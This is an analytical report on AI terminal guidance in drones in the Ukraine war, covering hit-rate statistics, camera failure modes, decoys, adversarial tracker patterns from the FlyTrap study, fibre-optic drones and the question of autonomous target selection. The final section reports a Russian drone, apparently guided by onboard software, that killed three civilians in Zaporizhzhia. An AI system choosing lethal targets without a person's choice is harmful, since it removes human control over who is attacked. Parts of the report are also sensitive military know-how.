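Sources disagree about how often manually flown drones hit their targets. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to 30 to 50%, mainly because of jamming, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%, according to the report in The Christian Science Monitor. Frontline operators interviewed by CSIS for its March 2025 study gave lower figures. They said that missions with small, cheap FPVs mostly had a success rate of 10 to 15%, and that only highly skilled pilots reached 30 to 50%. The choice of baseline greatly affects how much terminal guidance appears to help. A guided hit rate of 75% would be five times a manual rate of 15%, but less than twice a manual rate of 40%.

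Jajcay counted results for his own team, which had no AI guidance. In 43% of its sorties, the drone reached the right target, hit it and exploded. This is the best-defined baseline available, though it covers only one team. Older drones probably did worse. Zaloga, an analyst at the consultancy Teal Group, cites Ukrainian sources for a 10% hit rate among first-generation FPVs and suspects the true rate was lower. The EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks* relays a Russian claim of an equally low rate.

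The figures that other publications repeat most often come from CSIS, which says guidance raises drones' success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS says interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges allow for 3.5 to 8 times. It doesn't say how many flights the figures cover. The official who spoke to Reuters had already predicted about 80% in July 2024, when few drones had guidance. CSIS's interviewees may have measured their 70–80%, or they may have repeated an existing estimate.

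Litnarovych reports in *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* that The Fourth Law claims its TFL-1 module raises mission success by a factor of two to five. The company has elsewhere said "up to four times". Neither claim comes with a number of flights.

| Source | Sample | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, via The Christian Science Monitor, July 2024 | Most FPV units, flown by hand | Striking the target | 30–50%, new pilots as low as 10% |
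| The same official | None, a prediction for AI-guided FPVs | Striking the target | About 80% |
| CSIS, March 2025 | Interviews, number of flights unknown | Not defined, but a strike within a "reasonable radius" may count | 10–20% by hand, 70–80% guided |
| Jajcay, 2024–25 | One team over six months, flown by hand | Right target hit, warhead exploded | 43% |
| TFL-1 trials, via UAS Vision | 10 launches | A hit, not defined | 100% |
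| 412th Nemesis Brigade, via UAS Vision | First 20 combat uses of TFL-1 | "Success", not defined | About 50% |
| Bumblebee sales pamphlet, via The New York Times | Number of flights behind the rate unknown | "Direct hit" | Over 70% |

The Nemesis result is the table's only unit-level count for a guided FPV in combat, but 20 attacks are too few to establish much. About ten hits in that many attacks would be consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from 27 to 73%, a range that includes both no improvement on a skilled pilot and double that pilot's hit rate.

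### Attempts and hits

Jajcay's hit rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The 43% excludes missions that commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. With those included, the rate falls to between 20 and 30%. A quarter of the team's drones also had a fault that stopped them from taking off, which the crew usually found only while preparing the launch. If the crew could repair none of them, 100 drones would produce about 75 sorties and 32 hits.

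The hit rate of guided attacks can also be counted from the moment the pilot locks on to the target. Suppose 100 drones take off, 60 get close enough for the pilot to lock on, and 45 hit. The hit rate is 45% from launch but 75% from lock-on. CSIS calls its figure a "target engagement success rate" and doesn't say when an engagement begins. If interviewees counted manual attacks from launch and guided ones from lock-on, much of the reported improvement would come from this difference in counting.

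Hits are just as hard to compare, because sources define them differently. Under CSIS's "reasonable radius", a guided drone that hits the wrong part of a tank can still count. Jajcay uses a stricter definition, which excludes drones that strike the target but fail to explode. This happened in about 10% of his team's sorties, and counting them would have raised the team's hit rate from 43% to 53%.

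A hit may also do little damage. The New York Times reports that in April 2025 a Bumblebee struck a heavily protected Russian armoured vehicle, which kept moving until a second Bumblebee immobilised it. Most of the sorties Jajcay recorded were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already struck, so even an accurate hit often added little damage.

Crews don't always know whether a drone hit its target. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics told Reuters in 2024 that electronic warfare around valuable targets sometimes prevented visual confirmation of a strike. His company had by then delivered more than 10,000 units of its guidance software, and knew of three tanks that the software had definitely helped to destroy, along with many strikes on supply targets. Crews lose sight of the result most often in jammed attacks, which are the ones they bought the module for. The hit rate can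 therefore change greatly depending on whether they count unconfirmed attacks as hits, count them as misses or leave them out.

### Crews, targets and incentives

According to CSIS figures, FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while the best pilots reach 30 to 50%, so skill alone makes roughly a threefold difference. A fair test of guidance would therefore compare guided and unguided drones flown by the same pilot. If guided drones hit 70 to 80% of the time, a highly skilled pilot would hit 1.4 to 2.7 times as often with guidance as without it.

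Bumblebee's 70% comes from favourable conditions. The New York Times reports that the drone had no night camera and flew only by day, while Jajcay's team faced 14 hours of darkness a day in winter. Its manufacturer also appears to have chosen some of Ukraine's best-managed units to fly it. A Khartiia Brigade pilot who tested 15 semi-autonomous attack drones rated it the best, so the others probably do worse. However, crews saved their Bumblebees for important missions, mainly hunting artillery and supply vehicles behind Russian lines, which may be harder than the average FPV sortie.

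Manufacturers benefit from reporting high hit rates because these help sell their products. Ukrainian units also benefit from reporting hits, since verified strikes earn them points towards equipment. Verification limits false claims, but the points give crews no reason to record failed launches, and nobody can calculate a hit rate without those records. Russian sources benefit from reporting low hit rates, since a claim that 90% of Ukrainian drones fail makes Russian jammers look effective.

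A Khartiia captain and other technicians who use AI-enhanced weapons told The New York Times that these tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Terminal guidance may still raise the overall hit rate, because even a skilled pilot can't steer a drone once the link has failed.

### The HX-2 on the range and at the front

The HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, has the widest gap between test and combat results. A crew launches it from a catapult. Its software can identify targets, and after the pilot confirms one, the drone flies the rest of the attack on its own.

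Drones with terminal guidance rarely miss on test ranges. UNITED24 Media cites reports of 17 hits in 17 launches at Munster, Germany, in October 2025, and the German military has cited a hit rate above 90%. In a US Army exercise in Lithuania in 2026, 15 of 17 attacks succeeded and the other two were near-misses, according to an Axios report cited by UNITED24 Media. The drone maker Helsing claims hit rates at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya.

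The HX-2 hit in five of 14 cases (36%) at the front, according to a Ukrainian document submitted to the German defence ministry and described in Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*. In another front-line test, only 25% of the drones launched, which sources blamed on mechanical problems with the catapult.

It is unclear how far the guidance was to blame. Militarnyi lists unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls, while Defence24 blames Russian jamming. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* cites a German military presentation, according to which some of the drones lacked their AI terminal-guidance components. If those drones were among the 14, the 36% partly reflects drones without terminal guidance. Helsing disputes that the HX-2 failed and says the unit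 that tested it asked for more than 1,000 more.

Later reports are more favorable but no more precise. Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* cites soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade, who told the state-owned UNITED24 Media that about 80% of the HX-2s they launched hit their targets. The soldiers attributed the misses to faulty catapult launches or extreme signal loss.

For DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a reporter watched another crew near Pokrovsk, which had picked the day for its good weather. The drone's motor failed to start on the first attempt. The drone took off on the second, but clouds moved in, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew aborted the flight. The crew hit a truck on its next deployment. The pilot said the software cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed, so some hits may be on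 wrecks. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment.

The crew's sergeant put the hit rate of Helsing's older and simpler HF-1 at over 50% around Pokrovsk, after the company corrected poor early results. That is close to the Nemesis Brigade's 50% with TFL-1, which had also scored 100% in trials. Range tests mostly measure the last stretch of the flight, with a prepared drone, an open view and a target the crew already knows is there. In combat, many drones fail before reaching that stretch.

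### Where 100 sorties go

An attack succeeds only if the drone gets through five stages: launch, transit, finding the target, final approach and detonation. Multiplying the chances of getting through each stage gives the overall chance of success. Suppose that 75% of drones launch, 70% of those reach the area, 80% of those find the target, 40% of those complete the final approach and 90% of those explode. Then about 15% of attacks succeed, which is the middle of CSIS's range for drones flown by hand.

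Terminal guidance works on the last stretch of the flight. Even if it raised that stage's success rate from 40% to 100%, the overall rate in this example would reach only 38%, because the software cannot fix a dead radio receiver or a faulty fuse. Even then, the other four stages would each have to succeed about 93% of the time to reach 75% overall.

Jajcay's tally allows a similar calculation with real losses. It assumes that his categories don't overlap.

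| What happened | Per 100 sorties | Could terminal guidance have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43 | Not needed |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31 | Yes, if the pilot had already locked on |
| Hit the target but did not explode | 10 | No |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming | 3 | Only after lock-on |
| Lost to interference from other drones | 3 | Only after lock-on |
| Everything else, such as misses, crashes and dead batteries | 10 | Sometimes, mainly with misses |

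If guidance had saved every drone lost to enemy jamming and every drone in the last row, 94 of 100 drones would have reached their targets. About 19% of the team's drones that hit failed to explode, so those 94 would have produced 76 successful attacks, 1.8 times the actual number. This matches CSIS's 70–80%, but the software would have had to save drones with dead batteries and drones that jammers brought down long before the pilot saw a target.

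If guidance had instead saved half of the drones in those two rows, the team would have had about 60 successful attacks per 100 sorties, 1.4 times as many as before. A fourfold improvement on 43% is impossible, since it would need 172 hits from 100 drones. A hit rate could quadruple only for crews that start with a very low one and lose most of their drones in the last stretch of flight, as inexperienced pilots facing heavy jamming might.

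The cruise function of modules such as TFL-1 complicates the estimate because it also helps drones in transit, so some of any improvement in hit rate may not come from terminal guidance. Guidance also lets crews accept harder-than-average missions they would once have declined, so a unit could destroy more targets while its hit rate stayed the same or even fell.

### Drones and dollars per hit

The average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate, or 6.7 drones at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. CSIS gives a wider gap, with eight or nine drones per target without terminal guidance and one or two with it.

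The difference may come from counting the drones needed to make a hit likely, instead of the average number used per hit. At 15% each, eight drones have a 73% chance of at least one hit, and nine have a 77% chance. A single guided drone with a 75% hit rate has about the same chance, and two have a 94% chance. CSIS's numbers could also allow for targets that take several hits to destroy. The calculation treats each attempt as independent, but a jammer that stops the first drone will often stop the next.

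The table below uses Jajcay's $500 for a sortie and adds $70 for a guidance module.

| Comparison | Hit rate, by hand and guided | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's figures, taking the middle of each range | 15% and 75% | 6.7 and 1.3 | $3,330 and $760 |
| Jajcay's team, best case | 43% and 76% | 2.3 and 1.3 | $1,160 and $750 |
| Jajcay's team, half of those losses saved | 43% and 60% | 2.3 and 1.7 | $1,160 and $950 |
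| A skilled pilot and the Nemesis result | 40% and 50% | 2.5 and 2.0 | $1,250 and $1,140 |

Guidance lowers the cost per hit in every row because the module is cheap. Even a $100 module would add only $40 to $60 to the guided figures. An army can therefore have good reason to buy modules even if it doesn't believe the manufacturers' multiples. The saving in the last row is much less certain, because it is only 9% and is based on 20 attacks.

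These costs leave out the crew's time and the danger they face, both of which also fall if the crew needs fewer launches. A guided FPV may still not be the best weapon against a target within mortar range. Jajcay puts a mortar shell at under $100, so one guided hit costs at least as much as seven shells.

### What national totals can add

Ukraine claims 819,737 drone strikes for 2025, when it built an estimated four to five million drones, according to Army Technology (2026). Dividing strikes by drones built gives 16 to 20%, which is close to CSIS's figure for manual FPVs but does little to confirm it, because production includes reconnaissance drones, interceptors and drones still in storage, while a single reusable bomber can make many strikes.

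Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted about 105,800 verified strikes in January 2026 and 200,218 in June, according to *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). The ministry doesn't give the number of launches, so the rise could come from more drones, better weather or longer days as easily as from better aim. The spread of fibre-optic drones is another possible cause. Vivdych reports that their share in the National Guard rose from about a fifth to 70%.

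Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in February 2026 that the share of damage done by the military's unmanned systems grouping had risen from 4% to 33% since the summer of 2025. This widely shared figure is not a hit rate, although Litnarovych's headline, *Ukraine's Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps From 4% to 33%*, calls it "effectiveness". The share could rise simply because the grouping flew more drones or artillery fired less. Axe wrote in July 2026 that AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described, but gave no hit rates.

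### Why interceptor rates do not carry over

Some of the highest published hit rates are for interceptors, drones that attack other drones in the air. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, said that Merops, an interceptor from Eric Schmidt's operation, had a hit rate as high as 95%, according to The New York Times. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Drone AI Terminal Guidance* (2026) says another interceptor, the P1-Sun Long, brings down Shaheds "nearly every time".

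Guidance software can track a drone in the air more easily than a vehicle on the ground. A Shahed has a distinctive shape, stands out against the sky and cannot hide behind a treeline, whereas a truck on a road has similar objects around it and can stop under cover. The P1-Sun Long's developers trained its guidance on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions. Interceptors also usually work over friendly territory, far from the jammers that protect Russian vehicles. Some aerial targets, especially jet-powered Shaheds, are harder to hit because of their speed. But almost any solid hit will bring down a drone, while an armoured vehicle may keep driving.

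Air defence statistics often measure the share of incoming drones stopped rather than the share of attempts that hit. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026), for example, counts drones that Ukraine shot down or jammed by any means. If three interceptors chased each incoming drone and each had a 50% chance of hitting, Ukraine would stop 88% of the drones, even though half of all attempts would miss. These shares also vary widely. Three days before the air force reported 84%, Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026) presented that lower rate as a success.

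### How large the effect probably is

The benefit of terminal guidance depends on how often the link between pilot and drone fails. Suppose a skilled pilot completes 80% of final approaches when the link works and none when it fails, while the software completes 60% either way. The software does better overall if jamming or terrain cuts the link in more than a quarter of approaches. If the link fails in half of them, the pilot completes 40% and the software 60%, or 1.5 times as many. Where there is no jamming and the ground is flat, this pilot would do better without the guidance.

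For a competent crew facing regular jamming, the evidence best supports a roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times increase in the share of launched drones that hit. That would raise a crew's hit rate from about 40% to between 50 and 70%. The lower end fits the Nemesis count, and the upper end fits the best case from Jajcay's losses. Novices probably gain more, because the software replaces the part of the flight they find hardest. Their hit rate could plausibly double or triple from 10 or 15%. A general rise from 15 to 75% would require nearly every drone to launch, arrive, find its target and explode, which no published combat count shows.

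Ukraine could measure terminal guidance's effect on hit rates with little extra work. Its military already verifies strikes on video, so a few brigades would only need to log every launch and randomly switch guidance on or off for similar targets.

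## Where does camera guidance fail, and why did both sides turn to fibre-optic cable?

Terminal guidance helps only if the camera can see the target and the software can keep tracking it. Darkness, weather, clutter and deception interfere with this. The main alternative is to connect the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. In 2024 and early 2025, while machine vision was still unreliable, both armies concentrated on fibre-optic drones.

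### Darkness and fog

CSIS lists night, fog, rain and snow among the conditions that weaken both ordinary and infrared cameras. In poor light, a camera needs a longer exposure, so movement blurs the picture. If a drone turns at 30 degrees a second and each exposure lasts a thirtieth of a second, the camera swings through one degree, or about six pixels on a cheap wide-angle camera 720 pixels across. A tank 300 metres away is only about eight pixels long on that camera, so the blur is nearly as long as the target the software has to track.

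A thermal camera detects heat and works in the dark, but it costs several times as much as a guidance module. It can also lose a parked vehicle around dawn and dusk, when the metal and the ground may be equally warm.

In fog, the contrast between a vehicle and its background falls exponentially with distance. The fraction that remains is roughly e^(−3.9 × d/V), where d is the distance to the vehicle and V is the visibility, the distance at which contrast drops to 2% and a dark object can no longer be seen. If visibility is 1 kilometre, 31% of the contrast remains at 300 metres and 14% at 500 metres. A pilot who could lock on from a kilometre away in clear air may have to wait until the drone is 300 metres from the vehicle, and by then a portable jammer may already have cut the link.

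### Clutter, cover and speed

A muddy truck on a muddy road gives a tracker little contrast to follow, and the truck's shadow may stand out more than the truck. The Lancet-3 that hit a pile of debris probably lost its target against the background in this way. Towns are even harder, and CSIS reports that the dense buildings of eastern Ukraine often confuse both sophisticated sensors and well-trained operators.

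The software can also lose a vehicle, or switch to a similar one, when trees or buildings briefly hide it. A pilot who has watched a truck for a minute has an advantage because they may remember a detail such as a torn tarpaulin.

A target's speed causes the most trouble just before impact. A vehicle travelling at 80 km/h moves about 74 centimetres between frames at 30 frames a second. On the cheap camera, that is less than one pixel from 300 metres away but 13 pixels from 20 metres. The software then has to search a larger area, and if the vehicle is also turning, the object it is searching for looks different. It has about a second left to correct the drone's course.

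### Can AI see through decoys?

The summary of CSIS's study claims that AI-powered software "counters decoys and camouflage, which can deceive the human eye". But the study later calls decoys one of the most pressing challenges for automatic target recognition, because inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage confuse both algorithms and people.

The two passages do not flatly contradict each other, because the study presents AI as the solution to this problem. But it also reports that the AI then in use at the front was limited to basic recognition and tracking, and that developers still struggled with camouflaged targets. The summary's claim probably describes what good software could do more than what most drones did in 2025.

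Manufacturers are more confident. In 2025, WhoWhatWhy reported The Fourth Law's claim that its system could tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart. Decoys were evidently still a concern more than a year later, in October 2026, when LB.ua interviewed the company's communications director, Savanevskyi, about whether AI guidance can be deceived and what dummy targets achieve.

Both armies continue to build decoys. In November 2026, UNN reported that Russian forces in occupied Ukraine were setting up false firing positions with mannequins to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) also covered the mannequins. *Без права на ошибку* (Kolesnikov, 2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes Ukrainian decoys that include heat traps, false radio emitters and a vehicle made of plywood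 and tarpaulin. In Kolesnikov's account, a Russian operator sees a screen full of targets and knows that only two are real.

None of this shows how often decoys work. Soldiers may put up a mannequin because it costs almost nothing, even if it rarely attracts a drone. A state newspaper also has reason to portray its own side's operators as hard to fool.

How a decoy works depends on whether the pilot or the software chooses the target. If the pilot chooses, the decoy has to fool the pilot, because a simple tracker will follow a plywood tank as readily as a real one. If the software chooses, the decoy has to match a pattern the network learned in training. A network trained without images of decoys may label a plywood tank as a tank. Developers can add pictures of known decoys, but the enemy can then build different ones. CSIS says recognition models need continuous updates from the battlefield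 for this reason.

Even good software can waste many attacks if there are enough decoys. Suppose it recognises 90% of real tanks and rejects 80% of dummies. In a field with two tanks and four dummies, it will on average accept 1.8 tanks and 0.8 dummies as targets, so about 31% of its targets will be fake. With 20 dummies, it will accept four of them, and 69% of its targets will be fake. Decoys can therefore be worth building even if a manufacturer's claim that its software detects most of them is true.

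Stricter software would accept fewer dummies but also reject more real tanks, especially camouflaged ones. Better cameras can reduce both errors. CSIS reports that the thermal camera on Skydio's X10D, a reconnaissance drone, can help show whether a vehicle has run recently or been abandoned. Cheap attack drones seldom carry a comparable camera, though a reconnaissance drone can check the target first.

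### The FlyTrap experiments

Researchers have also misled trackers with printed patterns. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine (2025) tested this on drones that follow a person, as some consumer models do to film their owners. Such a drone estimates distance from the size of the box its software draws around the person, and flies closer if the box shrinks. The team printed patterns on umbrellas that made the software draw the box too small.

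The researchers first tested four tracking models whose workings they knew. In every run, the umbrella drew the drone to within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun. The result is less impressive because the runs started only 6 to 12 metres away, so some were already within that range. For safety, an experimenter also carried the drone forward by hand instead of letting it fly.

The tests on commercial drones were more realistic. The researchers flew three models ten times each, without knowing how their software worked:

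| Drone | Starting distance | Result in 10 flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, with no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Six crashes |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Eight crashes |

Only one of the umbrella designs worked on these drones. Its pattern looked roughly like a standing person, which may explain why it fooled software it was not designed for. The researchers also tested programs meant to detect such patterns. One program detected the basic patterns 61% of the time, but it detected versions adapted to evade it only 3% of the time.

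The study did not test any weapons, and its main result does not apply to them. Drawing a drone closer defeats the purpose of a camera drone but not of an attack drone, which is meant to reach its target. Even if an attack drone's tracking box shrank to a small part of a truck, the drone would still hit the truck.

A pattern that made the software lose the target would be more relevant to jammed attack drones. Xie and colleagues considered this less useful against ordinary drones because the operator can select the target again. The operator of a jammed drone can't, so losing the lock could end the attack or send the drone into something else.

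Distance is a further obstacle. The researchers designed their patterns for drones within 20 metres and found they might work at 30 or 40 metres when filmed in high resolution. To look as large from 300 metres as a one-metre umbrella does from 20 metres, a pattern would have to be 15 metres wide, which is longer than a tank. An attack drone flying at 60 km/h covers its last 20 metres in 1.2 seconds, so a small pattern has little time to divert it. Ukrainian developers also encrypt their software, which makes it harder to design a pattern against it. The experiments show that printed patterns can fool trackers in working products, but not that they would protect a vehicle from an attack drone.

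### How cable keeps the pilot in control

A fibre-optic drone receives its commands and sends its video as light through a glass fibre that unwinds from a spool on board. Neither jamming nor a hill breaks that connection. The pilot can steer, change targets or call off the attack until the moment of impact, as long as the fibre stays intact.

Fibre-optic drones emit no radio signals, which also makes their crews harder to find. The drone commander of Ukraine's Azov Brigade, call sign Yas, said in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* that radio detectors cannot pick up these drones. Russia's Knyaz Vandal, which can fly up to 40 kilometres, often lands and waits in ambush.

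*Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that Russia first used fibre-optic drones at scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian forces entered its Kursk region. The Ukrainians depended on one supply road between Sumy and Sudzha, so Russian crews knew where vehicles had to pass. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and withdrew in March 2025. Fibre-optic drones were only one cause, but they gave Ukraine a strong reason to copy the technology. By mid-2025 Ukraine was catching up, and it approved more than 80 of its own fibre-optic systems within months.

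The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that both sides had struggled with machine learning and had turned to scaling up fibre-optic drones instead. The previous summer, the head of a Ukrainian drone company had blamed weak guidance algorithms for slow progress. Russian developers worked on cable in parallel, probably because they did not want to wait for machine vision to mature. Armies had used wire-guided weapons for decades, so cable was a much smaller technical risk.

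### What the cable costs

The fibre-optic spool weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). A standard FPV drone can lift about 1.5 kilograms of explosive, so a spool would use up most of its payload. Manufacturers have to build a larger drone or fit a smaller warhead. They also have to rebalance the drone and allow for the higher power consumption.

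The pilot cannot manoeuvre as freely, because a sharp turn or an obstacle can snag or tear the fibre. DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) adds that the cable can be visible. TWZ relays a report that a Russian drone cut a Ukrainian drone's cable with its rotors. Although cable drones are immune to jamming, Yas estimated that about half of the fully working ones his unit sent out hit their targets.

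Range is less of a limitation than it once was. Most Ukrainian units fly cable drones 15 to 25 kilometres, and some are now working on reaching 40 to 50. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that a Chinese firm sells 100-kilometre reels in Russia. But if 20 kilometres of fibre weigh one kilogram, 100 kilometres weigh five, as much as a Hornet's warhead, so the sale of these reels does not establish that a useful attack drone can carry one that far.

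Spool quality is another problem because drone fibre has no protective sheath, and one kink or uneven turn can ruin it. Russia buys spools already wound in China, while many Ukrainian manufacturers wind their own on homemade machines, where a brief power cut can spoil a whole batch. One Ukrainian crew made three or four supply runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

In mid-2025 Yas put the price of a cable drone with a range of up to 10 kilometres at about $1,200, roughly twice the cost of a sortie with a guidance module. The fibre has since become more expensive. Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* (2026) reports that a kilometre of standard Chinese cable rose from $2.33 in January 2025 to $5.83 a year later. That raised the cost of 20 kilometres of cable from about $47 to $117, excluding the cost of winding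 it onto a spool.

China makes more than 60% of the world's optical fibre, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Faces Fiber Optic Price Surge from China* (2026). 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) reports that Ukraine makes no optical fibre and that Ukrainian drones destroyed Russia's only fibre factory in spring 2025. Both armies therefore depend on China for fibre and compete for it with companies building AI data centres.

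Estimates of how much fibre-optic cable the two countries use differ. Kyiv Post gives 50 to 60 million kilometres for both together, but Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* gives nearly 60 million for Russia alone in 2025. At 20 kilometres per drone, that is enough for three million drones. The maker of the Knyaz Vandal claims that Russia produces up to 50,000 of them a month, or 600,000 a year, so Russia's total probably includes many other drones or other uses.

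### The balance in 2026

Cable had become a standard weapon on both sides by 2026, but the published shares cover very different groups of drones.

| Date | Share using cable | Which drones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Under 5% | Yas's battalion in the Azov Brigade | TWZ |
| January 2026 | At most 15% | All drones along the front | Ukrainska Pravda |
| May 2026 | 90% | Russian attack drones in one part of Kharkiv Oblast | Gwara Media |
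| September 2026 | 70% | Drones used by Ukraine's National Guard | Vivdych |

The 90% figure comes from a Ukrainian drone operator quoted in Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026), and it may not hold elsewhere. Yas said his National Guard battalion used so few cable drones because good manufacturers had waiting lists of two to three months. Much of the later increase Vivdych reports may therefore reflect better supply.

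Ukraine's government has tried to protect that supply. Euromaidan Press reports that, since late March 2026, manufacturers have been able to adjust their contract prices when fibre becomes more expensive. Under fixed prices, some could not deliver without making a loss.

Russia led in fibre-optic drones in January 2026, when Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Syrskyi, said his forces were still catching up. Ukraine has since narrowed the gap, but no published count shows which army now uses more of them.

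Cable has not replaced onboard guidance. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported in October that both armies use AI-powered drones. Russia has developed some versions of its Molniya drone with machine vision and others controlled by cable. Beskrestnov warned in November that Russia was stepping up its use of the cable-controlled versions (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026).

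### Jamming left more than one choice

Jamming gave both armies a reason to let software finish attacks, but within about 20 kilometres of the crew, they could often keep a pilot in control by using fibre-optic cable instead. Armies may still choose software guidance at that distance because it is cheaper and lighter, because novices can use it, or because they cannot get enough good cable. Higher fibre prices make software guidance more attractive, so demand from AI data centres may indirectly lead armies to use more autonomous drones.

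At 100 kilometres, fibre-optic cable becomes very heavy, and a satellite link such as Starlink can fail during the final dive. A rule requiring a pilot to stay in control until impact would therefore hinder an army much less in attacks near the front than in attacks on supply routes far behind it.

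## Have drones already chosen their own targets?

Both armies have probably used drones that choose their own targets, though it is unclear how often. Ukrainian investigators have recovered Russian drones that had no way to receive commands from an operator and carried software for recognising targets. Ukraine's former defence minister and a Ukrainian drone maker have described Ukrainian trials of similar drones. But neither army has published a recording or flight log of a drone choosing its own target, so the evidence for every case is wreckage or testimony.

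### Where finishing ends and choosing begins

When a pilot locks an FPV drone onto a truck, the pilot has chosen the target and the software only steers the drone to it. A drone sent out to search is given an area and a list of object types, so two launches with the same settings could hit different things, depending on what was there. A practical test of whether a person chose the target is whether somebody could have pointed to that object before the drone attacked it.

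Some systems fall in between. If the pilot Mex puts a rough mark near two parked cars, his software may settle which one the drone hits. That would be target selection, because the software would be picking one object out of several in the area he chose. The drones in the June 2025 airfield strikes may have picked out weak points on the bombers, but that would be aiming, because a person had assigned each bomber.

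A drone that selects its own targets can make errors that hardly arise when it only finishes an attack. It has to judge every vehicle it passes while searching, whereas a drone sent after a truck that a pilot has already marked does not have to judge the other vehicles on the road. If recognition software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military one, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a searching drone has wrongly accepted at least one is 18% after 20 civilian vehicles and 63% after 100. One mistake is enough to trigger an attack, so a seemingly low error rate can still lead to many wrong attacks.

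### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to get past an apartment building, hit a wall where people were sheltering and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Kramer (2026) investigated a Russian drone strike for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian drone experts, commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told him that no pilot had guided the drone. By their account, Russian operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, using stored images of the terrain to stay on course. Once it was close, its software was to pick the exact target, most likely a propane tank, because its developers had trained it to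 recognise them.

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". He presumably meant that the developers trained it on computer-generated scenes, which can show a tank from every angle without anyone filming a real one.

The drone was one of about six flying together, and Ukrainian air defence officials said none of them gave off radio signals. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drones came in waves. Each of the investigators' findings excludes some explanations but not others:

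| Finding | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna | A pilot flying by radio | A pilot on a fibre-optic cable, or a flight to stored coordinates |
| No radio signals from the group | A drone sending video by radio | A cable or stored coordinates |
| Terrain images on the computer | Very little, since many drones navigate this way | A flight to stored coordinates |
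| Code listing types of target | A drone that could only fly to a place | A crash before the software had picked anything |

A drone steered by cable would have left a spool in the wreckage, but the published accounts describe only a camera and a minicomputer. The code is therefore the most important finding, because it is what distinguishes a drone that selects its own target from one that flies to a point on the map. Investigators could read the code because the computer was not encrypted, but they have not published it, so it is also the finding that outsiders are least able to check.

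Accounts differ on which drones' code investigators read. Kramer writes that the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was unencrypted. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says the data came from drones that had failed to explode, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says it came from both those drones and the one used in the attack. If Tu.no is right, investigators inferred the fatal drone's programming from other drones of the same kind. That would be reasonable, but weaker evidence than data from the fatal drone's own memory.

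Outside sources have confirmed only part of the account. Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters the debris of two other drones that had not exploded, and the published photographs show the computers inside them. Meduza points out that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. This was progress, since TechRadar had noted in July that no independent laboratory had identified the chip in a recovered Molniya, but it does not show what software the drones ran. Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

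The drone crashed before it reached the petrol station, so even if every Ukrainian finding is correct, it may not have chosen a target. Its software might already have picked out a tank and steered towards it, or the drone might still have been following its programmed route. In the second case, the target was still the one Russian operators had chosen before launch.

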